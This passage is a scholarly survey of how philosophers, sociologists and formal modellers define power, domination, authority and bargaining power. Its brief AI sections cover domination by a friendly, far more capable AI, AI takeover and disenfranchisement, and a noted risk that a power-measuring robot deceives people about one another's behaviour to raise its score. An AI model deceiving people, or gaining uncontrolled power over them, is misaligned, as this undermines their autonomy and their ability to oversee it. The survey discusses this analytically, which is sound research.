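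Pettit set out this view in his 1997 book *Republicanism*, named after a tradition of political thought that includes Machiavelli and many of the American founders. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define B as free in a choice to the extent that no other person or organised group, A, has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it voluntarily. Interference includes physically preventing B from doing something, penalising B for it, threatening a penalty, and deceiving B about the options, so A's lie about a fire in the library would count. Domination comes in degrees, and Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, restates the view that any degree of it makes a person less free.

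### The kind master

The main argument for this account concerns a slave whose well-meaning master mostly leaves him alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, as in Isaiah Berlin's "negative" conception, this slave has a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* draws two further consequences that many people find hard to accept. The slave would be freer than the slaves of a cruel master, and he would become freer still as he learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans agree that he would be better off, but they deny that he would be freer, because he can do as he likes only while his master remains well disposed. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

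Interference can also occur without domination. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her a drink that evening, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. If he refused out of spite instead, or even out of concern for her health, he would dominate her.

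### What makes power uncontrolled

Pettit first described dominating power as "arbitrary" and later as "uncontrolled", which he considers clearer. Such power can still be predictable, since a slave may be able to predict his master perfectly. Republicans disagree about what kind of control is enough to prevent domination. For Pettit, the people affected must control the power themselves, directly or indirectly, as Andrea controls Bob's. The political theorist Frank Lovett thinks it is enough that effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned reliably constrain the power. He defended this procedural view against Pettit's in *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012).

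The two accounts differ if a posted rule allows A to lock the doors only after ten at night, and a guard reliably enforces it, but B had no say in the rule. Lovett would not call A's power arbitrary, whereas for Pettit that would depend on who controls the rule. Neither defines arbitrary power as unjust power, because judging whether someone was free would then require a complete theory of justice.

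On both accounts, the protection has to hold even if A's wishes change. Since no protection is perfect, Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for how much is enough. B has enough protection if, by the most demanding local standards, B can look A in the eye and A's ability to interfere gives B no reason for fear or deference.

### The unused key

Whether the formal measures reflect A's key depends on how the modeller represents A. B has 2 bits of information-theoretic empowerment if the modeller uses A's actual behaviour, since A never locks anything. If the modeller instead assumes the worst that A could do, B has 0 bits, because A could lock every door but one.

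Guaranteed value builds the worst case into its definition. For a utility function u and a starting state x, it is

W_u(x) = the maximum, over B's policies π, of the minimum, over A's policies σ, of V_u(x; π, σ),

where V_u is the value that B obtains by the standard of u when B follows π and A follows σ. B chooses the policy with the best worst case. Oberman calls taking the minimum a normative commitment, and presents it as a quantitative version of Pettit's idea that power counts whether or not anyone exercises it.

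If A can lock three doors before B chooses, B can guarantee only the room that B likes least. With independent uniform rewards, the lowest of four has an average of 1/5, so B's guaranteed value averages 0.20. This is lower than the 0.50 for a hall with one working door because the worst-case A chooses which door to leave open and knows what B wants. Keys that lock fewer doors give intermediate results:

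| Doors A can lock | B's empowerment if A never uses the key | B's empowerment after the worst A could do | B's average guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| One | 2 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.60 |
| Two | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.40 |
| Three | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0.20 |

Unlike the basic measures, guaranteed value can also distinguish A's key from a rusted lock, because the modeller averages over chance events but takes the minimum over A's choices. If a faulty mechanism shut three random doors on one day in a hundred, B would still score about 0.80. This fits the republican view that only agents can dominate, and that the weather dominates only in a metaphorical sense.

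But a low guaranteed value does not by itself show domination. In a hall with only one door and no key-holder, B scores 0.50 although nobody has power over B. The gap between what B could achieve without A and what B can guarantee with A present is a better indicator. It is 0 in the one-door hall and 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 in the hall with the key. Even the gap can mislead in a case like Andrea's. If it is calculated after she hands Bob the key to the cupboard, he appears to dominate her, because she cannot guarantee herself a drink that evening. She can guarantee one if it is calculated before the handover, because one of her policies is to keep the key.

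### Harmless advice

The same reasoning applies to the person in Oberman's model who follows an AI system's advice in a share ε of cases. In the simplest example, the person does one task in each round, either a hard one, which they value at 1, or an easy one, which they value at 0. Without the system's advice, they would always do the hard task.

Suppose the system always recommends the hard task. The person does it every time, so they still obtain a value of 1 per round. But if the system had recommended the easy task, the person would have done the hard one in only 1 − ε of cases. The guaranteed value is therefore 1 − ε per round, even though the advice has done no harm. Oberman also defines an index of disempowerment that credits the system for its good behaviour. Here the credit of ε cancels the loss, so the index is 0. The guaranteed value corresponds to Pettit's view of the kind master,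 and the index corresponds to the view that unused power takes nothing away.

The result depends on the assumption that the person complies equally often however bad the advice is. Someone who accepted advice to do the hard task but refused advice to do the easy one would have a guaranteed value of 1 and the kind of check on the system that Pettit asks for. Oberman's model leaves out people who use the content of the advice to form a different plan, so the calculation can overstate their loss.

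### Measures that predict what others will do

Goal-attainment power is calculated from a prediction of how others will behave, whereas guaranteed value is calculated from a minimum. Heitzig and Potham require that a person's ability to reach a goal depend only on the probability of each course of events, given how the AI system and everyone else will behave. They predict what the AI system will do from its own policy, and what other people will do from a model of human behaviour, averaged over the goals those people might have.

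If a robot holds the key and its policy is never to lock a door, B's score is therefore the same as if there were no key, so a robot that maximised this measure would have no reason to give the key up. If a human holds the key, B's score falls only in proportion to the predicted probability that this person would lock B in. Suppose A would lock three random doors under one in ten of the goals A might have. B then reaches a chosen room with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.925. This probability would rise to 1 if A became kind enough never to lock a door, just as it would if the key were taken away. The measure therefore tracks expected interference rather than domination. That may suit Heitzig and Potham, who want it to reflect what people can reasonably expect of one another, for example because of social norms.

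### Whether probability is enough

Some philosophers think expected interference is all that matters. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argued in 2008 that non-domination is only another way of describing how secure people are from interference, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to William Paley in 1785. On this view, if the kind master is very unlikely to interfere, his slave's freedom is secure to that extent, and the mere possibility of interference does not reduce it further.

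Pettit replies that there are different ways to make interference unlikely. A ruler's advisers can try to make him a better person, or a constitution can make him less of a master, and only the constitution reduces domination. Lovett and Pettit add that they do take probability into account, since they want interference to be as unlikely as possible in each situation A's wishes might create, however unlikely that situation is.

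Let q be the probability that A wants to interfere and s the probability that A succeeds if A tries. Carter and Kramer care about the probability of interference, q × s, while Lovett and Pettit want s to be low whatever q is. In the table, interference means that A locks the three doors B likes best.

| Key-holder | q | s | Probability of interference | B's average expected value | B's average guaranteed value |
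|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, with nothing to stop A | 1% | 100% | 1% | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Hostile, with a guard on the doors | 50% | 2% | 1% | 0.79 | 0.79 |

B can expect to do equally well in both halls. Republicans say B should still prefer the guard, because B has a reason to flatter the kind key-holder, whose goodwill is B's only protection. But an account based on probability can allow for this too. If A would turn against B if B stopped flattering, then B cannot both do as B likes and speak freely to A, which already restricts B's options. The two sides disagree most clearly about a master whose kindness doesn't depend on anything the slave does. Republicans still call the slave unfree, although having a master doesn't affect anything that is likely to happen to him.

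### Groups that could form

Simpson argues that the republican standard makes freedom impossible. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could alone. Pettit cannot say that their benevolence makes the slave free, and nothing else restrains them, so Simpson concludes that they dominate him jointly. But everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position, because some group nearby could always overpower them. Dowding had called this the coalition problem in 2011.

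One possible reply is that only a single will can dominate. Simpson considers a test from Kolodny that supports this reply. We imagine that one person wants to interfere, hold everyone else's wishes fixed, and ask whether interference follows. In the case of three kind masters, it does not. Simpson answers that the test would also deny citizens the power to resist their government, since no citizen could resist alone. Pettit needs citizens to have that power, because it prevents the state from dominating them. So either groups that have not yet formed have real powers and dominate everyone, or they lack those powers and the state dominates everyone.

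Lovett and Pettit deny that every possible group has the power to act. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park each evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could attack her together. Two people who want to attack her can't do so unless each knows that the other wants to and both know when and where to meet. In a healthy society, sounding out a neighbour about this would be risky. By contrast, when a Black customer entered a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, the white customers might all know that if one of them ordered the newcomer out, the rest would help, and they would then dominate that person even if nobody spoke. Lovett later called such a group a "latent team". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018) contrasts latent teams with students who could in theory drive their professor from the classroom but have no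 reason to expect one another to join in. Citizens with a tradition of resisting abuses may be ready to act together against their government without being ready to attack a random individual.

Guaranteed value does not make this distinction by itself. Suppose two people can lock the library only by turning their keys in the same minute of a given hour. If they have no plan and each picks a minute at random, they have a one in sixty chance of locking B out. But the minimum over both people's policies includes the case in which they pick the same minute, so B has no guarantee of reaching the library. To follow Lovett and Pettit, the modeller has to exclude plans that people are unable to make together.

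Their reply refutes the claim that worst-case freedom is always nil, but it makes freedom depend partly on what other people think. Proposing an attack on a jogger is risky because most neighbours would be appalled. Simpson describes a village in India where a Dalit (a member of the group once called "untouchable") can safely use the common well only because everyone has come to reject the caste system. He concludes that freedom requires civic virtue, as older republicans believed, whereas Pettit wanted people's freedom not to depend on the goodwill of others.

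### A friendly and far more powerful AI

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied the republican account to AI. According to Bales, Sparrow argues that people should want to avoid domination by AI systems even if those systems never use their power. If AI systems were more capable than people and controlled the economy and the armed forces, they could control people at any time, and nothing would force them to take human interests into account. Even a friendly system would then dominate people, as a kind master does.

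Bales thinks domination in this sense would be likely under those conditions, but he notes that some people might deny that unused power disempowers anyone. On that view, which resembles Carter and Kramer's, the only danger from a friendly system is the chance that it will stop being friendly. He also mentions that AI systems that care about human flourishing might build institutions to prevent other systems from controlling people. These institutions might satisfy Lovett if their rules were effective and known to everyone, but Pettit would require people to control the institutions.

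Another possible response is to make the system unable to interfere. Pettit does not accept a moral commitment as a sufficient check, because its holder can act against it, but Simpson notes that Pettit makes an exception for internal checks that disable a person, as a phobia does. By this standard, a system that could lock the doors would dominate B even if it always preferred not to, but a system that was unable to lock them would not. It may be hard to tell which description fits a trained system, and the calculation depends on it. B's guaranteed value averages 0.20 if the modeller includes locking three doors among the system's possible actions, and 0.80 otherwise.

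## Authority, consent and acting together

Pettit holds that anyone who can order B to go through the red door dominates B unless B controls that power. Other philosophers ask whether B ought to obey the order. If B ought to obey, whoever gives the order has authority as well as power.

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. This definition is broad because almost any personal quality or circumstance can put someone in a position to impose their will. Weber therefore added a narrower concept, *Herrschaft* or "imperative control", which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Authority is the legitimate exercise of this control.

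These definitions use probabilities, like Dahl's M, but they do not subtract the probability that people would have done the same thing anyway. Weber's idea of obedience partly corrects for this, because people obey only if the command becomes the basis of their action. Dahl's man on the corner, who orders drivers to keep to the right when they would have done so anyway, therefore has no imperative control over them either. A Bedouin chief who levies contributions from passing caravans does have imperative control. A big bank that can dictate terms to smaller banks has it only if it can also give them orders and expect them to comply whatever the orders contain.

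### An official and an extortionist

Suppose A tells B to leave by the red door and will make B pay $100 for using any other. A could be an official enforcing a fire regulation with a fine, or an extortionist who would take the money by force. In both cases, B always uses the red door when told to and picks a door at random when A says nothing.

A modeller who records B's room and whether B still has the $100 will use the same Markov decision process for both versions. In both, M for B's taking the red door is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the channel from A's order to B's room has a capacity of 0.56 bits, and B's own information-theoretic empowerment is 2 bits, because B can still reach any room at a price. Any other measure computed only from states, actions and probabilities must also give the same number for both versions, because those inputs are the same.

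Most people would still describe the two cases differently. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a gunman's victim "was obliged" to hand over the money but had no obligation to do so. The official also coerces B, so the threat alone does not distinguish the cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coercion*, few people think coercion is always unjustified, because no society seems able to function without some authorized uses of it.

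Real officials and extortionists usually differ in ways that a model can represent. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* describes a legal form of authority in which people owe obedience to an impersonal set of rules, not to the official personally, and only within the limits of the office. They can also appeal to a higher official. An extortionist who can send B through whichever door he names has a channel of 2 bits, compared with the official's 0.56 bits. But an extortionist who cares only about the red door still lacks authority, even if his channel is as small as the official's.

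In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld defined terms that describe the missing difference. A right, in his strict sense, is a claim that puts somebody else under a duty. A legal power is the ability to change rights and duties by one's own choice. Suppose an owner posts a letter offering to sell land for $10,000. The recipient can bind them both by posting an acceptance, and if the land is worth $15,000, this power is worth about $5,000. The official has such a power over B, because the order creates a duty to use the red door that B did not have before. The extortionist's order gives B a strong motive but no duty.

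### Believing that a rule is legitimate

Weber grouped legitimate authority by whether people believe in the legality of the rules, the sanctity of tradition, or the exceptional qualities of a leader, which he called charisma. He did not ask whether these beliefs were correct. He listed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among charismatic figures while allowing that Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler. He held that, for a sociologist, legitimacy can only be the probability that people will have the appropriate attitudes and act on them.

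The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this descriptive concept with a normative one, under which a government is legitimate only if it meets some standard of justification. Formal measures can detect belief through its effects. Suppose A gives the order and then leaves, so nobody can collect the $100. If B believes in A's right to give the order and still obeys in 90% of cases, M is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. If B fears only the penalty, M is 0. But M doesn't measure whether A actually has that right, since an impostor in a convincing uniform would also score 0.65, and a genuine official whom B mistook for a fraud would score 0.

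The political theorist David Beetham proposed a standard that falls between the two concepts. Under this standard, power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. The impostor's power fails this test because B believes that officials must be properly appointed. To apply the test, a modeller would have to know what B thinks justifies an order, and could not infer this from B's obedience.

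### When an order gives a reason

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain when people ought to treat an order as binding. In the encyclopedia's summary of his account, a legitimate order is a "pre-emptive" reason. B should not weigh it against the other considerations, because it replaces some of them. The "normal" way to justify A's authority is to show that B would comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by following A's orders than by relying on B's own judgement.

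Suppose that in a fire, B would pick a safe exit 60% of the time by guessing and 90% of the time by following an official's orders. The official then has authority over B's choice of exit. The order has to replace B's own guess, because if B obeyed only when the two matched, B would gain nothing from the official's better knowledge.

A modeller could calculate that comparison if the reward function represented the reasons B really has rather than just what B wants. But the result might also favour obeying the extortionist, if he knew which exits were safe. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's test supplies reasons of the wrong kind. B may be wise to do as the extortionist says, but that doesn't give the extortionist standing to demand it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz conceded that many readers found his account implausible. He revised parts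 of it but defended the general approach.

### Giving up options by consent

B can also create a duty for itself. Suppose the owner of two of the rooms offers B $100 to sign a binding contract never to enter them, which a guard will enforce. B can decline and keep access to all four rooms, or sign and have access to two rooms plus the money. The table treats each combination of room and money as a separate future, with a reward drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

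| Stage | Futures open to B | Information-theoretic empowerment | Average optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| After the offer, before B decides | 6 | 2.58 bits | 0.86 |
| After B signs | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| After B declines | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |

The measures include B's power to make a contract if the modeller calculates them before B signs. Once B signs, B's score falls. A robot that tried to keep that score as high as possible after every step would steer B away from the contract, even though B may want the money more than the rooms.

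The robot that Heitzig and Potham describe would be less obstructive. It might delay carrying out an irreversible order, since waiting leaves the person free to change their mind, but it would eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not attain the goal. It would also ask for confirmation to guard against mistaken orders. In their example, a person gives or confirms an order wrongly 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. By their formula, the discounted chance of getting the intended result is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two.

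Confirmation can reveal that B signed by mistake, but not that A forced B to sign. If A had used force, B would still be in the same two-room hall with the same scores. The measures could help to assess whether B had a decent alternative, but examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) show that this doesn't always settle whether consent counts. John Locke thought that people could consent to a government tacitly, and some of his defenders treat continuing to live in a country as consent. David Hume compared such a resident to someone who was carried onto a ship and can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea, which suggests that consent doesn't count without a decent alternative. But soldiers who promise to lay down their arms if the enemy spares them also have a terrible alternative, and most people think the promise binds them.

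Another example in the entry has the same structure as the one about the official and the extortionist. If a chairman proposes a meeting and no board member objects, their silence counts as consent. Lea Brilmayer imagines that a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal, and again no one objects. The board has not consented this time, because the window washer had no standing to ask.

### Putting rights and norms into the model

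One possible fix is to add duties to the description of each state, such as whether B has a duty to use the red door. The official's order creates this duty, so the resulting state always shows whether the official gave the order, and the capacity of the official's channel rises from 0.56 bits to 1 bit. The extortionist's capacity stays at 0.56 bits because the extortionist's demand creates no duty.

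However, the official would keep the full bit even if everybody ignored the order, because a duty that nobody heeds still changes the state, much like a lamp. Extortion also changes people's legal relations, since the extortionist now owes B compensation. If the modeller adds that duty too, the extortionist's channel rises to 1 bit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a normative power as an ability to change rights and duties by following a specified procedure, which would exclude crimes. But the modeller then has to specify who can follow which procedure, so the calculation depends on a judgement about authority that it cannot supply.

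Heitzig and Potham instead account for norms in their predictions of how people behave. If people usually queue for the doors, B can count on reaching one without a fight, so B's goal-attainment power is higher. They expect their robot to follow norms that generally help people attain their goals, because breaking one would cause harm or confusion. They deliberately rely on facts about states, actions and probabilities, which they think a robot can infer more reliably than meanings. This also means the designers don't have to build their own list of legitimate rules into the robot.

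The prediction still doesn't show whether a rule is justified. Suppose custom bars B from the library, so that B can reach three rooms and scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The score is the same whether the custom excludes B's caste, excludes people who have stolen books, or assigns the library by a fair lottery. A rule against bribery may be justified, but if most clerks take bribes, the model will include bribery in what B can expect.

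A norm can rest on deception. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make it harder for them to attain their goals. Each person might then follow a norm only because the robot had falsely convinced them that everyone else did. Their scores would rise just as if the norm had been established honestly. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what its model predicts.

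### Power that belongs to a group

In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt defined power as the human ability to act in concert. Power belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together, so a person "in power" is someone whom a number of people have empowered to act in their name. Arendt would have said that the extortionist has no power, only violence, which depends on weapons and other implements. Even a tyrant needs people who will use the weapons. Weber had likewise noted that a ruler who can do without any claim to legitimacy before his subjects still depends on his relationship with his guards.

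The American sociologist Talcott Parsons compared power to money in a 1963 article. Money lets people obtain goods without bartering for each one. Power similarly lets an organisation get its members to meet binding obligations without negotiating each one. The members must see these obligations as legitimate because they serve collective goals, although the organisation may punish those who refuse. Trusted leaders can increase the total amount of power, much as banks can expand credit, so one person's gain need not be another's loss.

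Lukes objected that Arendt's and Parsons's definitions obscure conflict and power over people. Even if we reserve the word "power" for cooperation, we still need a word for the extortionist's ability to make B leave by the red door. Allen avoids the dispute by giving cooperation its own term, power-with, alongside power-over. The term is also useful in discussing AI takeover, because Bales relates disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer shapes civilisation, to a loss of power-with.

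### A door that needs two people

Suppose B and a third person, C, face a heavy door that opens only if both push at the same time. Each can push or not, and the door ends up open or closed. If C never pushes, B's action makes no difference and B scores 0 bits. If C always pushes, B alone decides whether the door opens and scores 1 bit. The table shows each person's score when the other pushes with the stated probability.

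| The other person pushes | B alone | C alone | Sum | B and C choosing together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Half the time | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.64 bits | 1 bit |
| Always | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The sum can therefore be too low or too high, and no single correction fixes both errors. Redundancy causes another problem. If three people push and two would be enough, none of them can change the result by stopping, so each has 0 bits although the group has 1.

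The group's bit can be divided into shares that add up. If B and C each push with probability 0.71, the door is open half the time, and knowing both actions gives 1 bit about it. Knowing B's action gives 0.38 bits, and then learning C's gives the remaining 0.62. But the shares swap if C comes first, so any division needs a rule for assigning credit, like those used in indices of voting power.

Goal-attainment power has the same difficulty. Heitzig and Potham take the probability that the person attains each goal, add these up and take the logarithm. In their preferred version, they square each probability before adding, so that reliable options count for more. They average C's behaviour over C's possible goals. If C is equally likely to want the door open or closed, B can keep it closed for certain but open it only half the time, which gives log₂(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.32 bits. B gets this score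 even if both of them want the door open. Heitzig and Potham mention in a note that groups could also be scored by their ability to attain collective goals, which would give B and C their full bit.

Their main proposal scores only individuals, and instead of adding up the scores, it gives extra weight to the least powerful. At one setting, if four people each have 1 bit of power, no gain to three of them could compensate for reducing the fourth to 0. This protects individuals from being sacrificed for a higher total, but it does not measure what people could do together.

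A group's score can also overstate its power, because it is calculated as if B and C were a single planner. Suppose each gains 1 if the door opens and loses 0.2 by pushing, whether or not it opens. B can expect to gain by pushing only if C is more than 20% likely to push. If each expects the other not to push, neither will, and neither can do better by pushing alone. Larger groups have more trouble coordinating. If twenty people all had to push and each independently did so 95% of the time, the door would open only 36% of the time. When a group has more people than the door needs, each can hold back and hope that enough others push. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue shared interests for this reason, unless members are compelled to contribute or are rewarded separately for doing so.

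Many philosophers defend political authority as a way of solving such problems. If someone calls "push now", and B and C each expect the other to comply, each goes from 0 bits to 1, although neither they nor the door have changed. This works even if the caller has no right to obedience, as long as B and C each expect the other to follow the call. Weber's Bedouin chief can coordinate his followers in the same way, and the power-with that they gain is also power-over the caravans.

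## Dependence and position in exchange networks

A person can have power over someone else by controlling something they need, even without holding office or making threats. Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) builds a theory of power-over on this idea. It defines power as a property of the relation between two parties, which may be people or groups. Emerson thought sociologists were wrong to treat power as an attribute of a person or group and rank everyone in a community by how much they had. The same person may dominate one neighbour and give way to another, so "X has power" means little until we know over whom.

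### Power as the other side's dependence

B's dependence on A, written D_BA, rises with how much B wants the things that A helps B to get. It falls as those things become easier to get elsewhere. The cost of the alternatives matters too, so a job offer in a distant city does less to free a worker from an employer than an offer from across the street. A's power over B, written P_AB, is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. The theory equates the two, in both directions:

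P_AB = D_BA

P_BA = D_AB

A lender, for instance, has more power over someone who badly wants to build a house, and less if that person can borrow elsewhere. Emerson left how exactly desire and alternatives combine to later research, so the equations give the direction of each effect on power but not its size.

Like domination in Pettit's sense, this power can exist without being used. It becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather not do. It also extends beyond the area where the dependence arose, so someone who depends on another person for love and respect may follow that person into crime.

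Dependence usually runs both ways, but equal powers do not cancel out, contrary to what Hobbes thought in 1640. Two inseparable friends may depend on each other equally, and so may two casual acquaintances, yet each friend can get far more out of the other than either acquaintance can. Emerson therefore distinguished two quantities. A's power advantage over B is P_AB − P_BA, and the cohesion of the relation is the average of the two dependencies.

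### Four ways to restore a balance

Two children, A and B, are each other's only playmates, and they take turns deciding what to play. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now depends less on B, while B depends on A as much as before. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, even if none of the children understood why.

Dependence has two components and the relation has two sides, so there are four changes that could restore the balance:

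| Change | Among the children | A wider example from Emerson |
|---|---|---|
| B wants less of what A offers | B loses interest in playing together | Members of oppressed groups lower their aspirations |
| B finds other sources | B makes friends with C or with another child | Home builders welcome a new lender |
| A wants more of what B offers | B gives A admiration that A comes to value | Groups give prestige to members who could easily leave |
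| A loses other sources | B and C join forces and deal with A as one | Workers organise collectively |

The first change is the least attractive for B because it reduces A's power, but B, like Elster's fox, gets no more of what it used to want. Emerson distinguished this change from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes so that a demand hurts less. A factory that learns to produce more cheaply can more easily accept a low price from a powerful customer, but the customer can then ask for an even lower price.

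Emerson used the fourth change to explain authority, which he treated as power that a coalition both supports and limits. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the same colleagues would side with the professor.

Emerson thought unbalanced relations were unstable, because using a power advantage creates tensions that push people towards one of the four changes. But he said that predicting which one required analyzing the particular case. The theory is therefore better at classifying changes after they happen than at predicting them, and it is hard to count a monopoly that lasts for decades as evidence against it.

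### Bargaining over 24 points

In 1978 Karen Cook and Emerson reported a laboratory method for testing these ideas, in which people bargained in small networks. According to *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016), everyone in the study had the same number of possible partners. All trades were equally valuable in the balanced network, while trades with the central person were worth more in the unbalanced one. Differences in profit between the central person and the others became very small in the balanced network but persisted in the unbalanced one.

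Cook and Emerson found that a position's power affected its occupant's behaviour even when the occupant did not know what the position was or how much power it carried. Concerns about fairness and commitments to particular partners restrained people's use of power. When power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments than men.

The 1978 study varied the value of trades, while Cook, Emerson and two colleagues varied the network itself in 1983, using a design that many later experimenters copied. Each participant kept one randomly assigned position and exchanged offers with neighbours over how to divide a fixed number of points. A pair that failed to agree got nothing, and each person could complete only one trade per round. The researchers limited what participants knew so that they would not simply aim for equal profits.

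One of the networks was a line of five people, in which each pair of neighbours could divide 24 points. The two people at the ends could also trade with each other, but for only 8 points. The middle person was the most central by every conventional measure, and in earlier experiments on communication the most central person had usually become the leader. But in this experiment the two people between the middle and the ends did best. They took an average of 13.97 points when they traded with the middle person and 15.43 when they traded with an end person, according to figures reproduced in *Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987).

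The limit of one trade per round explains why. Five people can make at most two trades, so somebody is always left out. If two trades take place along the line, that person is either in the middle or at one of the ends, never in second position. A person in second position can always trade with an end neighbour who has no other good partner. The middle person has two partners, but each of them can trade with someone weaker instead. If everyone could trade with both neighbours in the same round, nobody would have to outbid a rival, and the advantage of second position would disappear.

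Computer simulations of the same network gave the second positions an even larger share, 16.96 points from the middle person and 17.94 from the ends. In a simulated network of thirteen people, the corresponding figures were 19.34 and 20.00.

### Counting partners and rivals

Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton criticised Emerson's approach in 1988 and proposed an index based on paths through the network. A path of one step leads to a possible partner, which helps. A path of two steps leads to a partner's other partner, who is a rival. A path of three steps leads to someone who might draw the rival away, which helps again. As Centrality Zoo's *Graph theoretic power index* defines it, the index is the number of odd-length paths minus the number of even-length ones, counting only paths that do not intersect. On the line of five:

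end = 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0

second = 2 − 1 + 1 = 2

middle = 2 − 2 = 0

The index picks out the second positions correctly, but gives the middle and the ends the same score although the middle person earned more.

Another limit is that everyone in a line of four scores 1, which suggests equal power, although their risks of exclusion differ. If the two inner people trade with each other, both end people get nothing, but no single trade can leave out both inner people. In 1993 Markovsky, Willer and two colleagues revised the theory to account for the risk of exclusion. They distinguished strong-power networks, where some positions let their occupants take much more than others, from weak-power networks, where profits are more even. A line of three is a strong-power network because one end person must always go without. In laboratory versions, the middle person gets about 23 of the 24 points. *The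 incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* (2010) predicts strong power from two features, both present in this line: some people have only one possible partner, and nobody's partners can trade with each other.

In 2008 Willer and Pamela Emanuelson tested ten rival theories against one another. Neuhofer and colleagues report that the best was a version of the path index that also accounted for people's resistance to bad offers, while a theory descended from Emerson's came ninth. Willer had helped to develop the winner, so the ranking would be more persuasive from researchers with no stake in it. Most of the theories treat all trades in a round as simultaneous. On the line of five, though, once the middle person has traded with one side, the two people on the other side can trade only with each other and so bargain as equals. Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt argued in 2008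 that people who foresee such a loss of power should settle for more even splits.

### One formula for two kinds of network

Bonacich wanted a single measure that would cover both the communication networks in which central people lead and the exchange networks in which they do not:

c = α(I − βR)⁻¹R1

R is a table with a 1 for each pair of people who are connected and a 0 for every other pair. The final 1 is a column of ones, so R1 lists how many connections each person has. I is the identity matrix, α only sets the scale, and β determines how a person's score depends on the scores of that person's neighbours. Each neighbour adds α plus β times the neighbour's own score to the person's score.

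For the line of five with α = 1, ignoring the 8-point trade between the ends, this gives three equations:

end = 1 + β × second

second = 2 + β × (end + middle)

middle = 2 + 2β × second

If β is 0.3, substituting the first and third equations into the second gives second = 2.9 + 0.27 × second, so second = 2.9/0.73 ≈ 3.97. If β is −0.3, the same substitution gives second = 1.1/0.73 ≈ 1.51.

| β | End | Second | Middle |
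|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.19 | 3.97 | 4.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.3 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 1.10 |

When β is 0, the measure just counts connections, so the second and middle positions tie. A positive β ranks the middle position first, while a negative β ranks the second positions first, the middle next and the ends last, matching the order of profits in the experiment. Cook and her colleagues had expected the middle and the ends to be equally weak, so here the formula fit the results better than their hypothesis did.

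A positive β suits networks in which well-connected neighbours are an advantage. If people pass on news, β can be the probability that someone who receives a message forwards it to any given contact. The middle person's 4.38 is then the expected number of messages that result from telling both neighbours. Two are direct, the neighbours' forwarding adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 on average, and later rounds add the rest. (Some of these messages go back to people who have already heard the news.)

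A negative β suits bargaining, where a neighbour with many other options can more easily refuse a deal. A person's score falls when their neighbours are well connected, but rises when those neighbours' other partners are well connected too. The magnitude of β determines how much distant connections matter. In one of Bonacich's examples, a president has one subordinate, who has two subordinates. With α = 1, the president scores 1 + 2β and the president's subordinate scores 2, so the president scores higher only if β is above 0.5, meaning that orders are more likely than not to be passed down.

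Bonacich and Rodan, in *Comment & Response on Choosing the 'β' Parameter*, disagree about how much the choice of β's sign matters in practice. Bonacich holds that the sign depends on the kind of relation, not on people's motives. College football teams are rivals, but a team gains status by playing highly ranked opponents, so β should be positive. Rodan points out that in some networks both signs give nearly the same scores. A researcher who assumes that powerful neighbours are harmful may then take a significant result as confirmation, even though the opposite assumption would have fitted equally well. A similar problem arises in the line of three, where the middle person ranks first whether β is 0.3 or −0.3.

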